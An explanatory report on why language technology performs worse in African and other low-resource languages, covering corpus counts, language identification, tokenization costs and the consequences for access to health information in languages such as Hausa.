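# Language technology in low-resource and African languages: unequal performance and access to health information

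## Low-resource languages, language technology and health information

Language technology is software that works with human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition (which turns recorded speech into text) and language models. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and people use them to answer questions, translate and converse. All of these technologies work better in some languages than in others, and many African languages are among the worst served. The performance gap is the difference in measured quality when the same system does the same task in two languages. The representation gap is the shortfall between a language's share of speakers and its share of the data, tests and research behind the technology. Researchers want to know how far the representation gap causes the performance gap, and how the performance gap harms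 people who need information, especially about their health.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of languages in Africa at over 2,000. Other counts range from 1,250 to more than 3,000, because linguists disagree about which varieties are dialects and which are separate languages. Nigeria alone has over 500 languages.

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data (examples that people have marked with the answer a system should learn, such as recordings with transcripts) for building technology. Many such languages have few speakers, but Hausa is one with about 58 million first-language speakers and another 36 million second-language speakers, mostly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger. It has been Niger's sole official language since 2025, and the BBC, Deutsche Welle and China Radio International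 broadcast in it. Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) surveyed Hausa language resources in *HausaNLP*. They found only one Hausa dataset for detecting threats online, with about 800 posts, and a dataset for tagging parts of speech has 1,504 sentences. The few Hausa corpora (collections of text or speech) are scattered and hard to access.

Inuwa-Dutse (2025) points out in *NaijaNLP* that Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which have more than 175 million speakers in total, have a substantial literature that nobody has digitised. Only 27.6% of the 293 studies in that review contributed new data or tools.

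### The six classes, and a dispute over the label

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual way of grading languages by their resources. They sorted almost 2,500 languages into six groups by counting each language's labelled datasets in two large catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, which stood in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
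|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Numma-guhooni (Kenya), Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Fijian |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Afrikaans, Indonesian |
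| 4 | Underdogs | Much text, fewer labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Russian |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, French |

The number of speakers explains little of this. According to the paper, Dutch had 29 million native speakers and Somali had 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

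The method is crude in ways that matter for African languages. It counts a dataset of a hundred sentences the same as one of a million, and it omits datasets that are not in the two catalogues. The classes date from 2020, and most of the Hausa datasets in Muhammad and colleagues' survey are newer. The groupings also depend on which resources the method counts. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues, 2026) kept the Wikipedia count but replaced labelled datasets with entries in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts such as Wikidata. Its groups scored between 0.56 and 0.63 for agreement with the original six, where 1 is perfect agreement, and most of that agreement came from the huge class 0.

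A deeper objection to the term "low-resource" is that it covers several different shortages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) examines how 150 research papers use the term. Some used it for poverty or political exclusion, others for a lack of speakers, experts or devices, and others for a lack of data, software or linguistic description. A fourth theme was how much say a community has in what gets built for it. Data was the most common criterion, but some papers defined it as labelled data and others as any text online.

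Their best evidence that this matters is a comparison of two class 1 languages, Cherokee and Kalaallisut. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has fairly good digital support. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and a secure place in schools, but weaker digital support. More data would help Kalaallisut but do little for Cherokee, which needs children who speak it. Inuwa-Dutse similarly objects that sorting languages into "low" and "high" hides differences in grammar, spelling and tools that call for different remedies.

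The objection seems right about remedies. But the data sense of "low-resource" is still the useful one for the narrower question of why a system makes more mistakes in Hausa than in English, because these systems learn from data.

### How a system learns from a corpus

A translation system begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose output is at first gibberish. To train it, developers need a corpus of sentence pairs, each a sentence in one language with a human translation in the other. Training then goes round a loop:

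1. The system receives a Hausa sentence and, for each position in the English output, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.
2. The training program looks up the probability $p$ that the system gave to the piece in the human translation, and computes a penalty of $-\ln p$. If the system gave the right piece a 90% chance, the penalty is about 0.1. At 1% it is about 4.6.
3. The program shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and moves on to the next piece.

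During training, a language model makes a small correction each time it encounters a word, so a word that appears ten thousand times in the corpus leads to ten thousand corrections, while a Hausa medical term that appears twice leads to only two. Joshi and colleagues estimate that a competitive translation system needs millions of examples.

A language model is trained the same way, but without translations. It learns to predict how a text continues. The text already contains the answer, so any ordinary writing will work, which is why unlabelled text counts as a resource. Developers then train the model further on sample questions with good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

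When one model learns from many languages at once, it can apply some of what it learns from English text to Hausa. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it has reduced the amount of training data needed for low-resource languages. Muhammad and colleagues describe a project that adapted models already trained on other text to translate news in 16 African languages. The method worked for Hausa with 5,898 sentences, whereas training a model from scratch takes millions.

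Speech data is harder to obtain than text because speech recognisers are normally trained on recordings that someone has transcribed. English, Mandarin, Spanish and French have thousands of hours of voice data, while most of the world's languages have little or none, according to *Data imbalance & low-resource languages*, a guide from CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language in crises.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well any of this has worked. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems or languages.

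### Three meanings of bias

People who call a system "biased" against a language may mean that it makes more errors in that language than in others. A benchmark can measure this performance gap.

Health information in a low-resource language may also assume a different society from the reader's. An answer in faultless Hausa can include an emergency number that does not exist in Niger, or advice to cut down on foods that people in Kano don't eat. Translated training data could be one cause. Muhammad and colleagues describe a Hausa dataset of questions about pictures, made by translating 6,022 English questions and answers. The pictures and the choice of what to ask about them came from an English-language collection.

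Or they may mean stereotypes, as when a model responds as if someone writing in Hausa must be poor or unschooled. The three can occur separately. A system with no performance gap could still give Hausa speakers advice meant for people in Ohio, and a benchmark made of translated American questions would not reveal this problem.

### One health question in Hausa

Suppose a pregnant woman in Kano has a fever and asks her phone, *Ina da ciki kuma ina da zazzaɓi. Wane magani zan sha?* ("I am pregnant and I have a fever. What medicine should I take?") The case is invented, and the errors described below could happen but are not on record.

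1. **Speech recognition** turns the sound into written Hausa. Hausa uses pitch to tell some words apart and has western and eastern dialects, so a recogniser that learned from a few speakers in one place may mishear a woman from another. If it misses the first clause, no later stage can put it back.
2. **Translation into English** comes next. *Ciki* means "belly" as well as "pregnancy", and a weak system may produce "I have a stomach problem and a fever".
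3. **The answer** comes from a language model working in English. Without the pregnancy, it might suggest ibuprofen, which doctors advise against in later pregnancy. Even with a perfect translation it might assume a country without malaria and recommend rest and fluids, when a fever in a pregnant woman in northern Nigeria calls for a malaria test.
4. **Translation into Hausa** is the harder direction. Azime and colleagues found translating into African languages notably more difficult for models than the other tasks they compared, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it. A dropped "not" reverses the advice.
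5. **Speech output** reads the reply aloud. Everyday Hausa spelling leaves out tone, so the program has to guess it, and a wrong guess can turn one word into another.

Small error rates compound along such a chain. If each stage handled 95% of questions correctly and the errors were independent, all five would succeed about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Real errors don't follow this calculation exactly, because a good model can sometimes recover the meaning of a garbled transcript, and some mistakes do no harm. Some newer systems replace several stages with a single model that takes in Hausa directly and answers in it. This loses less information between stages, but may leave no English transcript in which a nurse or developer could spot a mistake.

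A woman who reads and types easily could skip the first and last stages, but many people cannot. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which text-based interfaces were useless to people who could not read, and people who could read but were new to the technology made many errors. The least educated users therefore depend most on speech recognition, the stage with the scarcest data.

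### Why the language of health information matters

English, French or Portuguese is an official language in most African states, and doctors usually train in one of them. *Towards multilingualism in global health* reports that medical schools worldwide teach in only about 50 languages. *Decolonizing medical education* (Hamad, Mustaffa and colleagues, 2025) counts 74 countries that teach medicine in a foreign language, most of them in developing regions, including Africa and the Arab world.

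Medical students in Nigeria are taught in English, while patients speak Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Pidgin or one of several hundred other languages. Nyinoh and Ogo (2026), in *Still teaching 1948*, cite research on medical students in the south-west, 70.8% of whom already used Yoruba with patients although nobody had taught them to. A doctor without that training has to translate each term during the consultation, with no agreed vocabulary.

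How much harm this does is less certain. Hamad and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, many of which reported trouble talking to patients. Of 450 students in Morocco, where teaching is in French, 48.9% struggled to communicate with patients. In Lebanon, by contrast, 88.5% of students felt confident taking a medical history in Arabic after training in a foreign language. Most of the studies come from Arab countries and rely on students' own reports rather than patient outcomes.

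Evidence about patients is patchy but points the same way. *Conveying hypertension message* found that all 11 printed health education materials in the South African clinics it covered were in English, though staff explained things aloud in a mixture of English and local languages. *Health-related word recognition and pronunciation by patients in Gauteng, South Africa* tested patients who were not native English speakers. Only 19.5% of them could adequately recognise and pronounce health-related words in English, and the patients did far better in their own languages. In interviews for *Mobile Health Information and Decision Support System Architecture*, about half of a small group of Ugandan mothers said they sometimes could not fully understand the information they received, especially when it was written.

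Hiring local staff does not always remove the language barrier. *Socio-cultural barriers to the delivery and utilisation of child healthcare services*, a study in rural Ghana, describes a nurse who spoke Ewe and imperfect Twi at a clinic where most caregivers spoke Konkomba, Chokossi or Bassari. Translation software would be very useful there, but these languages have far fewer speakers than Hausa, so there is less data to build it with.

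### Frontier models and locally deployable models

Whether software could help that nurse depends partly on which model she can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, and people usually access it over the internet. A locally deployable model is smaller and runs on ordinary hardware without a network connection, which suits a clinic with poor coverage, no budget for fees or a duty to keep patients' records on site.

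Models that score almost equally well in English can differ widely in African languages. Azime and colleagues compare models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 79.5 in English but only 52.6 in the African languages. Gemma 3 at that size needs a powerful computer. The older Gemma 2, in a version with 9 billion parameters that a good laptop can run, averaged 70.0 in English and 39.6 in the African languages.

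The gap between English and the African languages was 14 points for the frontier model and about 30 for the model that could run in a rural clinic. Frontier models have improved a good deal since GPT-4.1, and by late 2026 the best had nearly closed the gap on some tests in Swahili and Yoruba. These gains do not help a health worker whose phone has no signal. A score for "AI in African languages" also means little without the model, the language and the date of the test.

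## Counts of text, speakers and research by language

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 World Bank post by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler. Mahler plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. The languages of rich countries have plenty of addresses, while those of low- and middle-income countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers, have too few for their size.

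Web addresses are a rough measure, since a page with one line on it counts as much as a whole book. Corpora come closer to what developers actually train on. Azime and colleagues looked at Wikipedia and at FineWeb2, a huge public collection of web text in languages other than English. African languages have 53 of the 341 active Wikipedias, but all 53 together hold less than 5% of the 65 million articles. German alone has 4.6%. (These figures date from June 2025, although the report came out in October 2026.)

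The gap is wider in FineWeb2. Russian has 605 million documents, or 13.3% of the total, and French has 332 million. African languages together have less than 0.5%, or fewer than 23 million documents, so Russian has at least 26 times as many. Many Africans also read English, French or Portuguese, which these counts do not treat as African. But nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, so the representation gap is very large even allowing for that.

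The text is also unevenly spread within Africa. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains existing models further on African text, lists each language's share of FineWeb2 in tokens, the units of text that a model processes: 3.3 billion for Moroccan Arabic, 2.5 billion for Afrikaans, 1.1 billion for Swahili, 730 million for Somali and 400 million for Amharic. Afrikaans has about 7 million first-language speakers and Amharic more than 30 million, so Afrikaans has about 25 times as many tokens per speaker.

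### How software works out the language of a page

Nobody can read four billion documents to see what language each is in, so developers use a program called a language identifier. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe how they built the collection:

1. They took the text of web pages from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, made between 2013 and April 2024. They set aside the 40% or so that an identifier labelled as English.
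2. They ran a second identifier, GlotLID, on the rest. It compares the short sequences of letters in a document with those in sample texts from 1,880 languages, then gives the likeliest language and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. They threw out documents with low confidence. The cut-off for each language was the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9:
$$\max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$
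4. They removed near-duplicates, and then documents that looked like junk, such as those with a lot of repetition or none of the language's commonest words.

The third step greatly affects the counts. In experiments with Swahili, the best cut-off was around 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the documents that the identifier had labelled as Swahili. Keeping them all would make the count of Swahili documents on the web nearly three times as high.

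Even a low false positive rate can leave a rare language's corpus mostly in other languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.02% for the language identifier GlotLID on African languages, meaning that it wrongly assigned to a given language about one in 5,000 texts that were not in that language. Suppose a language has 20,000 real pages and the web has a billion pages in other languages. At that rate, even if the identifier finds every real page, it adds 200,000 false ones, and 91% of the resulting corpus is in the wrong language. Actual errors are less evenly spread because they mostly come from closely related languages, but the result is realistic. Penedo and colleagues report that false positives sometimes make up more than 90% of the data for a small language closely related to a large one.

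To reduce this contamination, they listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, and checked how many documents contained none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had none of the listed words, so they filtered those corpora again. A manual check of three languages showed that the extra filter raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30% in some cases.

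Scores on clean text also overstate how well language identifiers work on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked native speakers to label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight identifiers on them using the F1 score. This score combines the share of lines an identifier assigns to a language that are really in that language with the share of that language's lines it finds; 100 is perfect. GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, averaged over the languages it covers. AfroLID, an identifier made for African languages, scored 43.5 on the 23 languages it covers in the set.

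These scores may still be too high, because the team found its web text with existing identifiers and was unlikely to pick up a language that none of them recognises. General-purpose language models did no better. In a separate comparison on African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, though the test included Bible passages, which are GlotLID's main training material for rare languages.

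Poor language identification can make a count too low as well as too high. If the identifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are discarded or added to another language's corpus. The figure for Moroccan Arabic is especially doubtful because even native speakers often disagreed over which kind of Arabic a line was in.

### Wrong, narrow and machine-made text

In the best-known audit of web corpora, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) checked 205 corpora by hand and found that many of the automatic language labels were wrong. Newer corpora use better identifiers, so the audit is now largely out of date, but mislabelling persists. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that the recent collections FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 both have much more Bosnian than Serbian, although Serbian has more speakers. This is probably because identifiers confuse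 the two languages. Africa has similar pairs, such as Kinyarwanda and Rundi, whose speakers can largely understand each other.

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an attempt to make audits cheaper by having an AI agent check the Slovak part of FineWeb2. The checks can run again each time someone rebuilds the corpus. But people who know the language still have to decide what to check for, so auditing Hausa or Wolof text this way would still require speakers of those languages.

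Even correctly labelled text can be of limited use. Penedo and colleagues traced the sources of documents in FineWeb2, treating each combination of a language and a script as a separate corpus. In 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora, or about 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 203 corpora had at least 10,000 documents. A model trained mostly on scripture may learn a language's grammar, but its training data will contain little about medical topics such as antibiotics.

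Machine-translated text is harder to spot than text in the wrong language. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) notes that large web corpora contain machine translations that can pass for human work. A model trained on them learns the mistakes and odd phrasing of older translation systems. Detection is least reliable in low-resource languages because translation quality varies so much between languages, subjects and systems that a detector trained on one kind of text often fails on another.

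Wikipedia offers a rare chance to measure how many articles come from translation tools or bots, because it records how people made each page. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) includes an audit of 889 articles in many languages. The audit flagged articles created with Wikipedia's translation tool, and articles for which accounts with names ending in "bot" had created the page or done most of the recent editing. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages.

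That doesn't mean that 41.5% of Swahili Wikipedia is bad, because the articles covered a chosen set of topics, a person may have carefully corrected a translation, and the name of an account is only a clue. There seems to be no such estimate for African-language pages on the web as a whole. The result still weakens any measure that treats a Wikipedia page as a sign of people writing in a language, as Joshi and colleagues' six classes do. Such a count is nearly meaningless in extreme cases like the editions in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, which contain millions of automatically made pages according to *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024).

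### Readiness categories

Azime and colleagues used text counts and other measures to sort African languages into four categories. They wanted to know which languages researchers could include in tests of AI safety, so "ready" means ready for such a test, not that the technology works well.

| Category | Number | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
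| Mostly ready | 10 | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging | 33 | Bambara, Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu, Lingala, Luo, Moroccan Arabic, Tigrinya, Wolof and others |
| Foundational support needed | All the rest | Tigre, Wolaytta and roughly 2,000 others |

Any language missing from FLORES-200, a set of test sentences translated into about 200 languages, goes straight into the bottom category. Nigerian Pidgin is the only exception, because so many people speak it. For the other 58 languages, the team compared the amount of text in FineWeb2, how well Google's Gemini translated into the language, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak it had a national AI policy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one.

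The last criterion is odd because a language can move up when a government publishes a document. Morocco was still writing its policy, which may help explain why Moroccan Arabic is only "emerging" despite having more text in FineWeb2 than any other African language. The team gives no weights or cut-offs for combining the four measures, so nobody can check how much each one counted.

In the Ghanaian clinic described earlier, the nurse spoke Ewe, classed as "emerging", and Twi, classed as "mostly ready", but the three languages that most caregivers spoke are all in the bottom category.

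### Weighing languages by their speakers

Anyone who wants a single number for how well technology serves the world has to decide how much each language counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make that choice explicit. They begin with the utility of a technology in language $l$, which is its performance relative to the best possible:

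$$u_l = \frac{\text{performance}_l}{\text{theoretical maximum performance}}$$

Where there is no clear maximum, they use the best score in any language. Next comes demand, which depends on the number of speakers $n_l$ and a setting called tau ($\tau$):

$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

Global utility is the sum over all languages of demand times utility:

$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} \cdot u_l$$

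The measure runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where every language has perfect technology. Each speaker counts equally when tau is 1, and each language counts equally when tau is 0, however few people speak it, with values in between as a compromise.

Take a world with three languages, which have 900, 90 and 10 million speakers and utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

- With $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so $M_1 = 0.81 + 0.054 + 0.001 \approx 0.87$.
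- With $\tau = 0$, each weight is one third, so $M_0 = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$.
- With $\tau = 0.5$, the weights follow the square roots of the speaker numbers and come to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which gives 0.77.

The choice of tau also changes which improvement looks best. Raising the smallest language from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 0.005 to $M_1$, while raising the largest to a perfect score adds 0.09. The same changes add 0.17 and 0.03 to $M_0$, so the small language then matters more. The right tau depends on whether fairness is owed to speakers or to language communities, which no data can settle. When Blasi and colleagues balanced the two, their priorities included Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology.

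For translation from English, the estimates are 0.25 for $M_1$ and about 0.005 for $M_0$. $M_0$ is so low because only 101 languages had any published results. Both figures cover research from 2021 and earlier, before chatbots were widely used, and exclude unpublished commercial systems. The 0.25 also depends on the choice to divide each translation score by 70, the highest score found, which came from translating between Serbian and Croatian. Few language pairs are so similar, so 1 is not a realistic target for translation between English and Hausa.

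The formula assumes that equal performance helps everyone equally and that all speakers are comfortable with the standard form of their language. The team's own data give reason to doubt the second assumption. In a test of spoken questions, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

### Research attention, wealth and speakers

Blasi and colleagues also counted the translation studies they collected by language. There were 25 on translating German into English and 33 on English into German. Swahili had one in each direction, although they estimate that almost three times as many Swahili speakers as German speakers know no English. Oromo, with 28 million speakers who know no English, had one study in total.

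To find out what predicts this attention, they searched an archive of more than 60,000 papers for the names of languages. They then fitted nine statistical models to the number of papers per language. Each model had one part for how many papers a language gets and another for the extra chance that it gets none. Each part could use the number of speakers, the speakers' estimated gross domestic product (GDP), or neither. They compared the models by how well they predicted paper counts for languages left out of the fitting.

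GDP was a better predictor than the number of speakers. On the team's scale of predictive accuracy, the model that used speakers in both parts was 69.8 points worse than the one that used GDP in both, with a standard error of 13.2. The model that used neither was 437.1 points worse, so the number of speakers still predicts a good deal.

They concluded, tentatively, that the economic power of a language's users drives the development of technology for it. They estimated a language's GDP by giving its speakers a proportional share of their country's economy. For example, the 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl are 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. A language's GDP is therefore its number of speakers multiplied by national income per head. The analysis compared speakers weighted by income with speakers alone, and none of the nine models used both measures in the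 same part. The result shows that research follows wealth as well as population, but it can't show that wealth is the cause, since rich countries also have more universities, more internet users and longer traditions of publishing.

Working on more languages does not seem to benefit researchers either, since the number of languages in a paper did not help predict how often other researchers cited it.

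### Language policy, schooling and colonial rule

Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Are We?* that African languages have so little text because government policies favour foreign languages. By their count, Nigeria recognises only three of its 512 indigenous languages, and only at regional level. Schools that teach in an African language usually do so only in the early years, alongside a foreign one. Newspapers and official documents therefore appear mainly in English, French or Portuguese. People get little practice writing their own language, phones and websites support it poorly, and little of it ends up online to be collected. Official recognition does not guarantee use either. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but the Union's website and documents are in English and French.

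Adebara and colleagues draw their evidence from Sahara, a benchmark they assembled from 30 public datasets covering 517 African languages. Only 45 of these languages appear in more than one dataset. The rest have just samples for training language identifiers. Amharic is in 11 datasets, Yoruba in ten and Hausa in nine. Adebara and colleagues say that the 45 generally have official status or are the language of a large majority in their country, and that this shows policy-driven differences in data "directly impact" how well models work.

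The paper shows a loosely measured correlation. It does not report how many of the other 472 languages have official status, or test whether status predicts the amount of data once the number of speakers is taken into account. Governments tend to recognise languages that are already large and have a written tradition, and researchers would choose those languages anyway. The category "official status or a large majority" also mixes the policy explanation with the population one.

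Comparing individual languages gives some support to the view that government policy affects how much text a language has. The South African state used Afrikaans for decades in government, schools and universities, and Afrikaans has more than twice as much text in FineWeb2 as Swahili, which has many times more speakers. Somalia gave Somali an official Latin alphabet in 1972 and made it the language of administration and schooling. Somali has nearly twice as many tokens as Amharic, despite Somalia's poverty and decades of war. But Afrikaans speakers are also richer than most Africans, and Somalis abroad probably write much of the Somali text online.

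Adebara and colleagues mention "historical policies" but say little about colonial rule. Khanna and Li (2025) argue in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that colonial rulers ranked languages and that today's technology continues the ranking. They scored 7,613 languages on vitality (number of speakers, and whether children still learn the language) and on "digitality" (presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of datasets and models). About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored high on vitality and low on digitality. Khanna and Li call these languages "Invisible Giants" and find many of them in formerly colonised parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas.

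The category's name is misleading. The study describes these as languages with millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages in the world have even one million. It also says that it divided languages at the median, yet its figures put 60% of languages above the median for vitality, when at most half can be. The general pattern probably holds despite these mistakes, since other counts also find African languages with many speakers and little text. The evidence for the colonial explanation is mainly a map. The study did not compare colonised countries with similar ones that were not colonised, and it acknowledges that data from a single point in time cannot establish what caused the gap.

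Colonial rule can't fully explain the shortage of text in African languages. Ethiopia was never a colony, apart from a short Italian occupation, and Amharic was its language of state throughout, yet Amharic has less text in FineWeb2 than Swahili or Somali. Poverty and late access to the internet must account for some of the shortage. Policy very likely matters too, because people write more in a language that their schools and governments use, but how much it matters is unknown. A better test would follow the amount of text over time in countries that change their language policy. Niger, which recently switched to Hausa, could be one.

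### What the counts leave out

*Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (Grützner-Zahn, Gaspari et al., 2024) reviewed nine papers that measure how well technology supports different languages. All nine found large inequalities, but their methods differed too much for their results to be sensibly compared. Some measured quantity, such as the number of datasets or tools, and others measured quality. A language can do well on quantity but badly on quality. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* gives the example of Meta's speech recognition, which the company says covers 1,600 languages. Such coverage has not made the technology reliable in local communities, where people report mistranslated medical and farming advice.

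Counts of public text also may not reflect how much text in each language frontier models were trained on, because the companies that make them do not publish their training data. Azime and colleagues suggest that these companies may have more or better text than the public corpora contain. The quality of a model's answers also need not fall in proportion to the amount of text in a language, because models can apply what they learn in one language to another (cross-lingual transfer).

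Most importantly, a corpus count does not measure whether a model's answers are correct. Hausa is rated "fully ready", but none of the four measures behind that rating tests whether a model would give the woman in Kano the right advice about her fever.

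## Experiments on why models do worse in some languages

African languages have little text online, and models score worse in them than in English, but this does not prove that the shortage of text causes the lower scores. Researchers have proposed five causes for the gap: too little training text, software that splits words badly, competition between languages for a model's limited capacity, failure to carry facts from one language to another, and a last stage of training that is mostly in English. A language short of text usually has the other problems too, so comparing languages can't easily separate their effects. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train many small models that differ in only one respect.

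### The amount of text

Azime and colleagues compared how much text 14 African languages have in FineWeb2 with how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did in each. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the languages in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, while Wolof, which has little text, had some of the worst.

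They advise caution because 14 languages is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the true correlation for translation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. FineWeb2 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4o's unpublished training data. Some scores may have little to do with the amount of text. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic sentences about as well as English ones but did much worse at translation, perhaps because of how it splits up Amharic script. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation score to known faults in the test sentences.

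Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, changed the amount of text directly. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and measured the loss, the average penalty $-\ln p$ on unseen text (lower is better). In one set of runs, they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English, which left less text in the other languages. Loss in those languages was steady until English reached about 40% of the total, then rose. In another set, they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English. Loss in the other languages stayed about the same, even when English made up 60% of the total.

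The harm in the first set therefore came from the other languages having less text of their own. The harm was modest, and scores on question-answering and similar tests did not fall in either set.

Repeating scarce text helps only up to a point. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimate how much a language's text is worth when a model reads it more than once:

$$S = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

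Here $U$ is the number of different tokens available, $D$ is the number the model is trained on, including repeats, and $\lambda$ sets how fast repeats lose their value. The first pass counts in full and each later one counts for less, so the total never exceeds $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, Amharic's 400 million tokens in FineWeb2 could never count for more than 1.2 billion. The team saw these diminishing returns in its own training runs on Swahili.

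### Tokenization

Before a model can process a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common way of building the list, byte-pair encoding, works like this:

1. Start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three.
2. Find the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, and add the joined pair to the vocabulary.
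3. Repeat until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 250,000 entries.

If a tokenizer is trained on mostly English text, *medicine* soon becomes a single token. The Hausa word for fever, *zazzaɓi*, is too rare to get its own token, so the tokenizer might split it into *z*, *azz*, *a*, *ɓ* and *i*. The model then has to learn what those pieces mean together from the few examples in its training data. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word.

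Suppose a 20-word message takes 26 tokens in English (a fertility of 1.3 tokens per word), and its 20-word translation takes 52 (a fertility of 2.6).

- **Price.** Companies usually charge by the token. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, uses prices for GPT-5 of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A million such messages, with replies of the same length, would cost $325 in English and $650 in the other language.
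- **Context length.** A model can take in only so many tokens at once. A limit of 128,000 has room for about 98,000 words of English but 49,000 of the other language, so the model loses the start of a long conversation sooner.
- **Computation.** Most of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it doubles. One step, called attention, compares tokens with each other and grows with the square of their number: $26^2 = 676$ comparisons become $52^2 = 2{,}704$, or four times as many. Attention is a small part of the work for a message this short.

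Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training a model. This is probably wrong. Developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many pieces. The cost only doubles under the usual estimate, which Longpre and colleagues use, that computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

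Somide measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, on the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English averaged 1.22 tokens per word. The table lists the fertility of some of the African languages beside GPT-4o's average score on three tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics. GPT-4o's tokenizer is from the same family as GPT-5's.

| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-4o's average score |
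|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.64 | 69.1 |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 37.0 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 74.4 |
| Twi | 1.91 | 41.6 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 63.6 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 59.3 |

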